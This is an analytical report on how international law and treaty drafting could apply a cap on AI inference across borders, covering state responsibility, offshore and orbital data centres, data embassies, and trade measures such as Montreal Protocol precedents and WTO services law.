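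The word "ensure" in a treaty can be less strict than it sounds. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered states' duty "to ensure" that the companies they sponsor follow the rules on deep-sea mining. It read this as a duty to make the best possible efforts, which a state can fulfil even if a company breaks the rules. Drafters who want a hard cap should therefore avoid "ensure" or say explicitly that the total itself is binding.

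### When a company's inference is an act of state

The main rules on attributing conduct to states are in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice has relied on them and considers many of them to reflect customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they accept them as binding.

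Under these articles, a state commits a wrongful act if its conduct breaches one of its international obligations. Private conduct counts as the state's own only in limited situations. In its commentary, the International Law Commission notes that the law could in theory attribute to a state everything its citizens and companies do, but does not, partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. Three of the articles matter most for inference.

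Article 4 covers the state's own organs, including ministries, armed forces, courts and local authorities. If a US government department rents chips in São Paulo and runs a model on them, the United States is running that model, even though the rental is a commercial transaction.

Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. Suppose Germany let a private company issue inference permits to other firms. Issuing a permit would be an act of Germany, but selling chatbot subscriptions would not, because the company would not be using its public powers.

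Article 8 covers people or companies that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The standard of control is high. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that heavily subsidizing the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, and having general control over them did not make the United States responsible for their abuses. The United States would have needed effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test of "overall control", but the Commission points out that the case concerned individual criminal responsibility.

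A tax break for data centres in Brazil would therefore not turn a company's inference into an act of the United States, but an official instruction to serve a particular model from São Paulo could. The other parties would need evidence of that instruction, which is much harder to get than evidence of where the chips are.

Under the Commission's commentary, the conduct of a state-owned company is presumptively not attributable to the state, because the company is a separate legal person. The presumption fails if the company exercises public powers or the state uses its ownership to bring about a particular result. For example, Computer Weekly reported that Nvidia had agreed to ship 18,000 AI chips to Saudi Arabia's state-owned Public Investment Fund. If a company owned by the fund sold API access on those chips, its everyday sales would not automatically be attributable to Saudi Arabia.

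### What binds a state outside the agreement

Brazil owes the parties nothing under an agreement it hasn't joined. Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* says a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. Under Article 35, Brazil could accept a particular duty in writing without joining the agreement. For example, it might agree to protect the servers that check where chips are but refuse any limit on inference.

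The parties might accuse Brazil of helping the United States to break its promise. Article 16 of the Commission's articles makes a state responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act, but only on several conditions:

- The state that receives the help must itself commit a wrongful act.
- The helping state must know the circumstances that make the act wrongful.
- The help must contribute significantly to the act, and the helping state must intend it to do so.
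- The act would also have been wrongful if the helping state had committed it.

The intention requirement comes from the commentary. The text of Article 16 mentions only knowledge, so it is debatable whether the article covers a state that knows what its help will be used for but provides it for another reason.

Brazil would not meet the last condition. It has no inference limit of its own, so running the same models would not be wrongful for Brazil. Brazil would not be responsible under Article 16 even if one of its ministers openly invited American companies to escape the limit.

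The article also fails in a less obvious case. Suppose Germany, a party to the treaty, lets its companies sell chips and cooling equipment to a Brazilian AI provider that serves customers worldwide. Brazil is not bound by the limit, so there is no wrongful act for Germany to aid. To cover these sales, a treaty would need its own rule on assistance, like the one in Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It forbids parties to assist "anyone" in an activity that the convention prohibits to a party, so the recipient doesn't have to be a state or to have broken any law.

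### The duty to prevent harm from one's territory

A state outside the agreement still has duties under customary law. One is due diligence, the duty to take reasonable steps to stop activities on its territory from seriously harming other states.

The rule's best-known origin is a dispute over a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes such injury in another state. The tribunal limited this rule to cases with serious consequences and "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. Canada was answerable for the damage even though it had not run the smelter.

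The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 added the element of knowledge. Two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice did not establish who had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them and should have warned approaching ships. It held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". Control over territory did not by itself prove knowledge, but the Court allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence because it could not freely gather evidence inside Albania.

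That approach to proof would help a party whose inspectors can't enter a Brazilian data centre. Satellite images, electricity records and earlier warnings might together show that Brazil must have known about a large site. They would be much weaker evidence that it knew about the 16 chips a dangerous model might need.

The International Court of Justice's climate opinion explains what due diligence requires when harm comes from many private actors in many countries. The Court found that every state, including those that have not joined the climate treaties, must use the means at its disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate system. A government needs laws, administrative procedures and an enforcement system, and must supervise them properly. The standard rises with the seriousness of the risk and with the state's resources. A state can breach the duty before any harm occurs, and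 it is not excused because other states contributed too.

The Court also dealt with the objection that private companies produce most emissions. The wrongful act is the state's own failure to regulate them, so nobody has to show that the companies' conduct was an act of the state. The same reasoning would apply to AI companies if states had a duty to regulate inference.

It is doubtful that they have such a duty under customary law. The Court was applying a long-established duty to protect the environment, backed by decades of climate science, and no comparable body of evidence shows that ordinary inference harms other states. An answer about pump design that a Brazilian company sends to Munich may undermine Germany's limit, but Germany has no general right to have less inference done worldwide. Supporters of a duty could still argue that AI risks, like climate risks, cross borders, build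 up from many private decisions and depend on governments to control them.

Due diligence is more relevant when someone uses inference to cause a specific harm. Suppose Germany gives Brazil evidence that AI agents running in a named São Paulo data centre are attacking German hospitals. Brazil could no longer plausibly claim ignorance, and Germany could expect it to investigate and have the provider suspend the attackers' account. If Brazil did so promptly, it would have met its duty even if the attackers moved elsewhere.

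Governments disagree about whether even this rule is binding for computer networks. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology, but listed this as a voluntary norm. Germany would therefore have a reasonable but uncertain case against Brazil.

### Who would answer in each case

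| Case | State that could answer | For what | What a complaining state would have to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-service | Germany | Exceeding its limit or failing to control imports, if the treaty counts requests by user | Tokens sent to German users and, under a duty of conduct, the measures Germany failed to take |
| Offshore-fleet | United States | Failing to control its company abroad, if the treaty covers this | Who runs the fleet, how much it served, and what the United States failed to do |
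| Rented-chip | Germany | Failing to control the Munich firm's use of foreign chips, if the treaty covers this | The rental, the firm's use of the chips, and what Germany failed to do |
| Any of the three | Brazil | Failing to prevent serious harm from its territory | A serious risk, Brazil's knowledge of it, and reasonable steps it did not take |

In the foreign-service case, no government is answerable for the inference itself. Germany could be answerable to the other parties if it had promised to limit what its users receive. If that promise were a duty of conduct, Germany could defend itself by showing that it had required reports from business customers and acted against providers that refused to cooperate. It would not need to show that it had stopped every private user.

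The offshore-fleet case depends most on the treaty's wording. If the agreement limits only inference on a party's own territory, the United States still complies when the company moves its chips abroad, even if the government knows where they went. If the government had encouraged the move to get around the limit, the other parties could argue that the United States was not performing the treaty in good faith. This argument would be much weaker if the government had simply done nothing.

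In the rented-chip case, Germany has direct authority over the Munich firm, so it would be the state most clearly answerable under a treaty that covers companies' use of computing wherever the chips are. If the firm rented chips in Virginia instead, Germany could breach the treaty by failing to control the firm, and the United States could breach it by failing to control the data centre. The climate opinion confirms that an injured state may pursue each responsible state separately.

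A complaining state wouldn't have to prove that the extra inference hurt anybody, because according to the International Court of Justice, damage matters for compensation but is not a condition of responsibility. A state that exceeded its limit by 15 billion tokens a day would have to stop, and might have to give assurances that it would not do so again. To get compensation, another state would have to show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the breach and its own loss, which would be very difficult if the breach were a general excess of inference.

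Any party could probably complain of a breach if the agreement protects a common interest, such as preventing a catastrophe. The Court took this view of the climate treaties. It is less clear that any party could complain if the agreement only shares out inference to protect jobs. In either case, a court might not hear the complaint, because international courts need the consent of the states involved and generally won't decide a claim that depends on ruling against an absent state. If Germany were accused of helping the United States breach the limit, a court might refuse to hear the case without the United States.

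### Treaty wordings that follow a company abroad

General international law leaves the offshore-fleet case to the treaty, so the drafters would have to choose wording that covers the company's operations in São Paulo. Existing treaties offer several models, but most were written for weapons, fissile material or pollution. The table compares how each would probably apply to the Californian company if an inference agreement borrowed its wording.

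| What the state's duty covers | Existing example | The company runs the fleet itself | Its Brazilian subsidiary runs the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any place under its jurisdiction or control | Nuclear test-ban treaties of 1963 and 1996 | No | No |
| Activities under its jurisdiction or control | UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, on pollution | Arguably | Doubtful |
| Activities on its territory, under its jurisdiction, or under its control anywhere | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article III | Arguably | Doubtful |
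| Persons or territory under its jurisdiction or control | Anti-personnel mine ban of 1997 | Probably | Doubtful |
| Its citizens anywhere | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII | American staff only | American staff only |

Whether the United States is answerable for an American company's data centre in São Paulo depends largely on whether the treaty refers to places, activities or persons. The test-ban wording would not cover the data centre, because it is not a place under American jurisdiction. Running it is arguably an activity under American jurisdiction, because the United States may regulate its own companies abroad. But a government seeking a narrow reading could reply that the activity takes place in Brazil and that Brazil has the primary right to regulate it. The mine ban's reference to "persons" makes that reply harder, provided the treaty says that persons include companies.

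The nuclear clause is narrower than it appears. It requires safeguards on nuclear material in peaceful activities within a state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or "carried out under its control anywhere". The last phrase would cover a US government fleet in São Paulo, but not the Californian company's, because "its" refers to the state and the company's control over its chips is not control by the United States. An inference limit could fix this by covering activities under the control of a party *or its companies*.

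Another nuclear safeguards rule worth borrowing comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency's model agreement, under which safeguards on exported material end in the sending state once the receiving state has assumed responsibility for it. An inference treaty could keep the sending state responsible for exported chips until another party to the treaty accepted them. The United States would remain responsible for chips sent to Brazil for as long as Brazil stayed outside the treaty. If the chips went to Germany instead, and Germany was a party, it would become responsible once it accepted them.

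Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention deals with territory and nationality separately. Each party must prohibit people and companies on its territory, or elsewhere under its jurisdiction, from doing what the convention forbids states to do. It must also extend its criminal law to its nationals anywhere, but this duty covers only "natural persons", meaning human beings. Under an AI agreement with the same rules, the United States could have to prosecute an American engineer who ran a forbidden model in São Paulo, but the nationality rule would not cover the company that employed the engineer.

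This would suit a ban on a dangerous model better than a cap on total use. Individual engineers can recognise a forbidden model and refuse to run it, and the threat of prison gives them a strong reason to refuse. But an engineer who answers ordinary requests may not know whether the company is above its cap. The company could also replace its American staff in São Paulo with Brazilians.

Subsidiaries create a gap in all five wordings. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice treated a company as Canadian because it was incorporated and had its registered office in Canada, although Belgium argued that most of its shareholders were Belgian. If the Californian company put its fleet into a company incorporated in Brazil, that second company would normally count as Brazilian. The International Law Commission notes an exception for companies that are merely a vehicle for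 fraud or evasion, but the parties would have to argue case by case about whether it applied.

A clearer clause would require each party to control inference by every company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is on its territory, wherever the chips are and whichever subsidiary runs them. It would cover the offshore fleet in both columns of the table. Each party would also need a matching domestic law. In the United States, Congress would have to clearly indicate that the law applies abroad, because American courts otherwise presume that a statute applies only within the country.

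The main objection is that this makes a state answerable for chips it can't inspect. Brazil could also forbid the company to hand over records, leaving the company unable to obey both governments. These problems are a good reason to impose a duty of conduct. The United States could fulfil it by demanding reports from the parent company, checking them against chip sales and revenue, and punishing false statements. A hard cap on foreign inference would give the other parties more certainty, but some governments might refuse to accept responsibility for figures they can't check.

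### Data centres under another state's law

In the examples so far, the state where the chips are located also governs the data centre. That isn't true of a data embassy, which Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* describes as a data centre located in one country but under the legal jurisdiction and control of another. The first data embassy came from a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg, under which Estonia keeps copies of government data in Luxembourg.

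Saudi Arabia has proposed offering the same arrangement for AI on a much larger scale. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). The consultation closed on 14 May. Introl expected the final law in early 2026 (*Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation*), but the draft was still under review in June 2026, according to Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026). The law would take effect 60 days after official publication.

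Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law has three types of hub. A foreign government alone would operate a Private Hub, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). TransPerfect Legal's *Saudi Arabia’s Global AI Hub Law* describes the other two. In an Extended Hub, an outside company would run the site under shared oversight. In a Virtual Hub, an approved service provider would host foreign AI systems under the jurisdiction of the customer's home country.

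Suppose the United States is a party to an inference limit and Saudi Arabia isn't. If the US government operated a Private Hub in Riyadh, its inference there would be an act of the United States under Article 4. The site would also be under American control, so even the test-ban wording would cover it. A treaty limited to a party's "territory" would not cover it, because Riyadh remains Saudi territory whatever law applies inside the building.

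A Virtual Hub is harder to classify. If the Californian company's model ran there, American law would govern the system while a Saudi provider controlled the machines. The United States could argue that its jurisdiction covered the company's software and data but not the place. The parties could avoid this dispute by requiring any state that accepts legal jurisdiction over a hub to count the hub's inference as its own.

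If Saudi Arabia were a party and the United States weren't, Saudi Arabia could not escape its duties by passing a law that put the hub under American jurisdiction. The Vienna Convention doesn't allow a state to use its domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty, and a hub agreement with the United States would not cancel Saudi Arabia's earlier promises to the other parties. But Saudi inspectors might have no right to enter the hub, so a party that wanted to host data embassies would need to secure inspection rights before giving a non-party jurisdiction over them.

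### Data centres at sea

A data centre on a ship is subject to the state whose flag the ship flies. On the high seas, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives that state exclusive jurisdiction, with few exceptions, and requires it to exercise effective control over the ship. A ship flying the American flag would be a place under American jurisdiction, so the test-ban wording would cover its chips. A host-state rule based only on territory would not cover them on the high seas, which are no state's territory.

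But the owner can choose the flag. If the Californian company registered the ship in Liberia, and Liberia had not joined the agreement, the test-ban wording would no longer cover it. The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in the *Saiga* case of 1999 that other states can't use this requirement to challenge the validity of a ship's registration. The parties could count the chips against the United States only if the agreement had a clause based on where the company is headquartered.

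The ship's position also matters. Brazil has sovereignty over the port of Santos and the waters within 12 nautical miles of its coast. Farther out, up to 200 nautical miles, it has exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands and installations used for economic purposes. If the company anchored the ship there for years and connected it to a cable, Brazil might call it an installation, while the company would insist it was still a ship. A treaty could avoid this dispute by counting all chips at sea against the operator's home state.

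### Data centres in orbit

The law connects chips in orbit to a state more firmly than it does chips in São Paulo. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it in space. A satellite on the American register would therefore probably fall under the test-ban wording, though a treaty should specify that a spacecraft counts as a "place".

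Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, states bear international responsibility for their "national activities" in space, including those of private companies, which they must authorise and continuously supervise. This is a stricter exception to the usual rule that private conduct is not a state's act. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility allow such exceptions when states agree to them.

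Article VI still wouldn't impose an inference limit on a state that had not joined one. Brazil would be responsible for a Brazilian company's satellite, but running a language model on it would not break any commitment Brazil had made. Article VI would make it difficult for a party to the limit, such as the United States, to argue that it was not responsible for inference on a private satellite.

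A company could try to choose a convenient state for its satellite, as shipowners do. A state counts as a launching state if it launches the satellite, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it, and one of the launching states has to register the satellite. If the Californian company launched from Florida through a subsidiary in a non-party, the United States would still be a launching state, but the two governments could agree that the non-party would register the satellite. The treaty doesn't define "national activities", so they might then disagree about which state had to supervise it.

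The drafters of an inference limit could copy Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Each party would be responsible for its companies' inference anywhere, and the other parties would not have to prove that the government had directed a company or failed to supervise it. This would cover offshore fleets more completely than any of the arms-control wordings, as long as the treaty defined which state a subsidiary belonged to. It would also be a much larger commitment than the one states made in 1967, when governments carried out nearly all space activity. Private companies run most of the world's inference, so a government that accepted such a clause would answer for mistakes and deception even by companies it had supervised with reasonable care.

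## Treaty rules for states that stay outside

The parties can't bind Brazil without its consent, but they can control what their companies sell to it and, within the limits of trade law, what they buy from it. The two most common treaty provisions on non-parties are a requirement that parties encourage them to join and restrictions on trade with those that don't meet the treaty's requirements, according to *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023), a paper on the planned treaty against plastic pollution. Under an inference limit, the parties could refuse to sell chips to Brazil, refuse to buy its AI services, reward it for joining, or penalise it for hosting companies that evade the limit.

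### Chips for members only

MIRI's 2025 draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, relies mainly on withholding chips from states that do not join. The first article of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the draft from *If Anyone Builds It*, allows only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

| What a state might want | If it is a party | If it is a non-party |
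|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Needs consensus of the executive council | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips | Unrestricted | Needs authorisation and tracking |
| Rental of monitored chips in a party | Allowed | Allowed, but the parties could ban it |
| API access to models in a party | Allowed | Allowed, but the parties could ban it |

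The draft is stricter about manufacturing equipment because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can supply new ones for much longer. Without the stricter rule, a state could join, build up a chip industry and leave. The rule on other advanced chips extends well beyond AI, covering any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, including the processors in modern phones and laptops.

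Under the draft, a Brazilian company could still rent chips in Virginia, because inspectors there would check that nobody used them for forbidden training. The notes on If Anyone Builds It mention bans on rental and API access as further steps "if need be", but give no criteria for what would justify them.

A treaty could test states for compliance instead of membership. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would stop exports of large quantities of advanced chips to any state that an international agency had not found to comply with its safeguards. Scher and colleagues need this kind of flexibility for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but has difficulty joining treaties because its status is disputed. They point out that Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party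 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

Withholding chips would reduce a non-party's inference only slowly. Suppose Brazilian companies own 100,000 H100s when the treaty takes effect, and breakdowns and obsolescence remove a fifth of the remaining chips each year. After five years the companies would have about 33,000. On the assumptions used earlier for 758 H100s, those chips could still give 700 million people ten answers a day, and a dangerous model might need only 16 H100s.

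### How non-parties could weaken the agreement

In a post about states that don't join, MIRI worries that a company outside the agreement could develop a more capable model than any available inside it, which would make inference more dangerous. The draft could contribute to this problem, because its training ban applies only in party states and outsiders with enough chips can keep training. The engineer in Munich would then have a reason to call a Brazilian model even if German ones were cheap and plentiful.

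MIRI also expects companies outside the agreement to undercut those inside, which must pay for compliance. Companies in undecided states might then lobby their governments against joining. Monitoring non-parties also costs money, and the burden is greatest early on, when there are many of them and few parties to share the work. MIRI wants the United States, China and other large economies to pay for much of this early work, so that smaller countries can join cheaply later.

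MIRI proposes to counter undercutting by banning imports of "AI services developed in non-party countries". Read literally, this wording fits the three cases poorly because it depends on where a service was developed. It would cover a Brazilian model that a German company ran in Frankfurt, where the inference already counts against Germany's limit, but not a Californian model that its developer served from São Paulo. An inference limit would need to define an import by where the chips are or who runs the model. Some services would also get past the ban, as they did in earlier attempts to block foreign services.

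Some parties might leave if a non-party caught up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a non-party that obtains enough chips to match the leading parties and starts building data centres to house them. The fastest construction of such a data centre took about four months, so Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal, which would let the parties respond in time to stay ahead. MIRI's draft would instead require a departing state to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters. That would protect the remaining parties from a sudden defection, but it could deter a cautious government from joining.

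### Selling access to outsiders or denying it

One argument for letting Brazilians use models and chips in party states is that the parties can monitor that use. If a Brazilian bank calls a model in Virginia, the provider has a record of the request and American inspectors can check the chips. If the parties cut the bank off, it might turn to a provider in São Paulo that reports to nobody.

Access to foreign AI services may also reduce a government's wish to own chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that countries between the two AI superpowers shouldn't try to supply everything themselves, but need enough capacity and choice to keep "dependence from becoming subordination". A country that had just lost its foreign AI services would have a strong reason to build its own. Access that the parties could withdraw at any time might not reassure it much, and a long-term supply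 contract would probably do more.

One argument for denial is that it gives states a reason to join. If Brazil can rent chips and buy answers without accepting inspections or a limit, it loses little by staying outside. Sales to outsiders may also use up the parties' own allowances. In the earlier invented example, 20 billion of the 95 billion tokens generated in state A went to users in N. Under a host-state rule, those tokens would use about a fifth of A's limit, even though N had accepted no limit. Outsiders could also train their own models on the answers, as Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of doing.

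The effect of denying access to a non-party depends largely on whether it can get chips elsewhere. A coalition that included the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could deny access without pushing much inference to places it couldn't monitor, because outsiders would have few chips to use. If China stayed outside and sold chips to Brazil, the parties would lose both their Brazilian customers and the records of those customers' use.

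Either policy could suit a cap on total use, provided the parties counted every token they sold to outsiders. There is no case for selling access to a model too dangerous for anyone to use.

### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful precedent for restricting trade with non-parties is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme, required parties to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-parties from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. Parties also had to discourage exports to non-parties of the technology for making the chemicals, and stop subsidising those exports. A non-party could be exempted from the trade bans if a meeting of the parties found that it complied with the controls and had submitted data to prove it.

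The Protocol also used its accounting rules to put pressure on exporters. It defined a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 a country could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. The same rule would work for inference. In the invented example, A generates 95 billion tokens a day, imports 40 billion, and exports 15 billion to B and 20 billion to N. Its consumption is 100 billion if it can subtract all its exports, but 120 billion if it can subtract only those to B. The rule would therefore give A a reason to want N to join.

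The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* reports that membership of the Montreal Protocol grew from 46 early ratifications, which included all the major producers, to every country in the world in 2009. The trade rules probably helped, but the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) concludes that nobody can separate their effect from that of the other incentives.

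South Korea is the best example of these rules' influence. It was expanding its own production of the chemicals and could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and staying outside the Protocol threatened its access to American and European markets. It joined in 1992. The OECD adds that South Korea had other reasons to join, including technical help and a ten-year grace period for developing countries.

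For India and China, money mattered more than the trade rules. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined until the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund to cover the extra costs of complying. The parties set aside $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million in case India and China joined. Once both had joined, the market outside the Protocol was small, so the trade rules gave the remaining countries a stronger reason to join.

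Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found an association between freer trade and faster ratification of the Protocol's amendments, but this doesn't show that trade policy caused the ratifications. According to Brack, who has studied the trade rules in detail, the negotiators later disagreed about how much the rules had been meant to attract members and how much to stop producers from moving abroad.

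A treaty limiting inference would attract members less easily than the Montreal Protocol did. Substitutes for CFCs were cheaper and quicker to develop than industry had predicted, so joining cost countries less than they had feared. A country that limits inference gives up something with no obvious substitute, so the parties would have to offer more in return.

### Products made with CFCs and services made with inference

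The Montreal Protocol dealt with three categories of traded goods, and each has a counterpart in AI. CFCs themselves resemble API access. A refrigerator containing CFCs resembles an application that calls a foreign model whenever somebody uses it. A circuit board cleaned with CFCs resembles a consultant's report written with a model's help, because neither finished product contains the restricted item.

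The parties restricted the first two. From 1993 they banned imports from non-parties of six groups of products containing the main chemicals, including refrigerators, car air conditioners and aerosols. For products "produced with, but not containing" the chemicals, Article 4 only required them to decide whether a ban was feasible. These ranged from electronics to flash-frozen food.

The parties' expert panel studied the question in 1993 and found that laboratories could detect traces of the chemicals in some products, but at great expense, and could detect nothing in others, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. The panel concluded that the cost of testing would far outweigh the benefit to the ozone layer. In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, the parties agreed that a ban was not feasible "at this stage" and asked the panel to keep reviewing the issue. By then most major producers had joined,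 so a ban would have achieved less.

UNEP's *Report Of The Fifth Meeting Of The Open-Ended Working Group* (1990) records a warning that such restrictions might also be hard to justify under world trade rules if officials couldn't tell whether a product had been made with the chemicals.

Both problems would be worse for inference. A report, a pump design or a piece of software may carry no trace of the model that helped produce it, and people often edit AI output before they sell it. Customs officers don't inspect services, which can arrive by email. If the São Paulo consultancy denied using AI, its German client would have little way to check. The parties could realistically restrict API access and applications that depend on foreign models, but not everything that foreigners make with AI.

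The threat of a ban may still have been useful. South Korea joined the year before the parties decided they couldn't restrict products like its electronics. Governments and companies would probably take a similar threat about AI less seriously, because they already know how hard it would be to carry out.

### Chemical weapons and carbon at the border

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets stricter trade rules for more dangerous chemicals. Parties may transfer the most dangerous group, which includes nerve agents, only to other parties and only for a few permitted purposes. Since 2000, the convention has also banned most trade with non-parties in a second group, which has some commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both mustard gas and some inks. Parties may sell a third group, common industrial chemicals, to a non-party if its government certifies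 what they are for, who will use them, and that nobody will pass them on.

Such a certificate would suit chip rental. A party could let a Brazilian company rent chips if the Brazilian government named the customer, stated the amount of inference and promised to prevent subletting. Chemicals are easier to control in one respect, because a shipment is a fixed quantity, whereas a rented chip can serve new customers every minute.

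The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, up from 87 when it took effect. Its trade rules influenced at least one of the most important, the United States. The American chemical industry's trade association warned that it could lose about $600 million a year in sales if the country stayed outside, and the Senate approved ratification five days before the convention took effect. But trade rules haven't persuaded states that see membership as a matter of security. Israel signed but has never ratified, and Egypt and North Korea have not signed. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American military strikes. Governments that regard AI as vital to their security may be just as hard to persuade with trade rules.

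The EU's carbon border charge deals with the problem the Montreal parties could not solve, because carbon emissions also leave no trace in a finished product. Since January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge based on the emissions from producing them. The foreign producer supplies the figures and an independent verifier checks them. Without verified figures, the importer generally has to use a default value, which the EU sets high enough to encourage producers to report. Importers can deduct a carbon price the producer has already paid abroad.

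A party could treat foreign AI services in the same way. A German company that bought a report from São Paulo would declare the tokens used to produce it, or accept a high default. But the EU chose a few bulk goods whose typical emissions per tonne are well known. One consultancy report might use no tokens, while another of the same length and price might use 20 million. Any default would greatly overcharge the first or undercharge the second. The method is more promising for API access, because a provider can count its tokens and the authorities can roughly check that count against the price.

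It is too early to measure the effect of the EU's carbon border charge on other countries, and there is no treaty for them to join. Brazil passed a law in 2024 to create a carbon market, and Turkey passed one in 2025. The charge gave both countries a reason to collect the money themselves rather than let the EU collect it, but both had been planning carbon pricing for years. Russia challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2025.

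### Trade law on AI services

The WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services that companies in one member country sell to customers in another, including over the internet. If Germany banned AI services from Brazil but allowed them from countries that had joined the inference limit, Brazil could make two main complaints.

The first objection would be discrimination, because GATS generally requires members to treat similar services from all other members equally. The second would be market access. In the 1990s many members, including the EU and the United States, promised to open their markets for computer services, which probably include calls to an AI model. A member that made this promise without reservations may not set a numerical quota on the service, even one that treats domestic and foreign companies alike. A limit in tokens looks very much like a quota. GATS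 exempts limits on the inputs to a service, so Germany could more easily defend a cap on chips in its own data centres, but that cap would not cover chips in São Paulo.

The closest case is a complaint that Antigua and Barbuda brought against the United States at the WTO in 2003. Antigua had licensed companies to take online bets from Americans, but US law banned the service. The United States had promised to open its market for "other recreational services (except sporting)" and argued that it had never meant to include gambling. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body held that the promise did include gambling, and that a complete ban amounted to a quota of zero.

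The United States then relied on an exception for measures "necessary to protect public morals or to maintain public order". The judges accepted that the ban was necessary for this purpose. But a member can use the exceptions only if it applies its rules without unjustifiable discrimination. The United States failed that test because a federal law on horse racing appeared to let American companies take bets remotely.

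An inference limit could fail in the same way. If Germany blocked a Brazilian company's service because its model was dangerous, but let a German company run the same open-weight model in Frankfurt, Brazil would have a strong case. Germany would also need a purpose that GATS recognises. If the model helped people make weapons, Germany could invoke the exception for protecting human life or health. GATS has no exception for protecting jobs, and its public order exception requires a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society.

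A separate exception covers essential security interests, but mainly in connection with military supplies, nuclear materials, and war or another "emergency in international relations". In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia over trade in goods, a WTO panel held that it could review whether such an emergency existed. A government could argue that the threat of an extremely dangerous AI model was an emergency, but that would be much harder to argue for ordinary chatbot use above a quota.

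A treaty would be easier to defend if its rules depended on what companies did rather than where they were based. If Germany joined and Brazil did not, Germany could still admit any Brazilian provider that reported its tokens and stayed within an allowance, much as the Montreal Protocol exempted non-parties that complied. Brazil would then have less reason to join, since its companies could sell to Germany either way. That may not matter if the treaty caps total use, because those sales would still be within the limit.

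The parties could also ask the WTO for a waiver. In 2003 its members granted one that let participants in the Kimberley Process, a scheme to stop rebel groups from funding wars with diamonds, ban trade in rough diamonds with non-participants. But WTO members normally decide on waivers by consensus, so a non-party with a large AI industry could block one for inference.

Trade law would probably make a ban more expensive rather than prevent it. Antigua claimed that the US ban on online gambling caused it losses of $3.4 billion a year, but in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate for only $21 million a year. The United States kept the ban and moved to withdraw its trade commitment on gambling, offering compensation to other members. Brazil could retaliate more effectively, and after it won a case about American cotton subsidies, the United States agreed in 2010 to pay it $147 million a year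 to hold off retaliation. The WTO has been unable to hear ordinary appeals since December 2019, but the EU and Brazil both belong to a substitute appeal arrangement, so a ruling in a dispute between them could still become final.

### States that tolerate evasion

The US rule of November 2026 on rented chips also exposes governments that tolerate evasion to penalties. According to Stan, the Commerce Department could restrict imports, impose new licence requirements or add names to the Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that American suppliers may not serve without a licence.

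These penalties would affect different people. Import restrictions could hurt Malaysian furniture makers that have nothing to do with AI. A licence requirement would slow the supply of chips to every data centre in the country, including those that follow the rules. Blacklisting would mainly affect the company that broke the rules, but its owners could start another. Members of an inference agreement could begin by blacklisting the company and restrict chips for the whole country only if its government kept letting new companies replace it.

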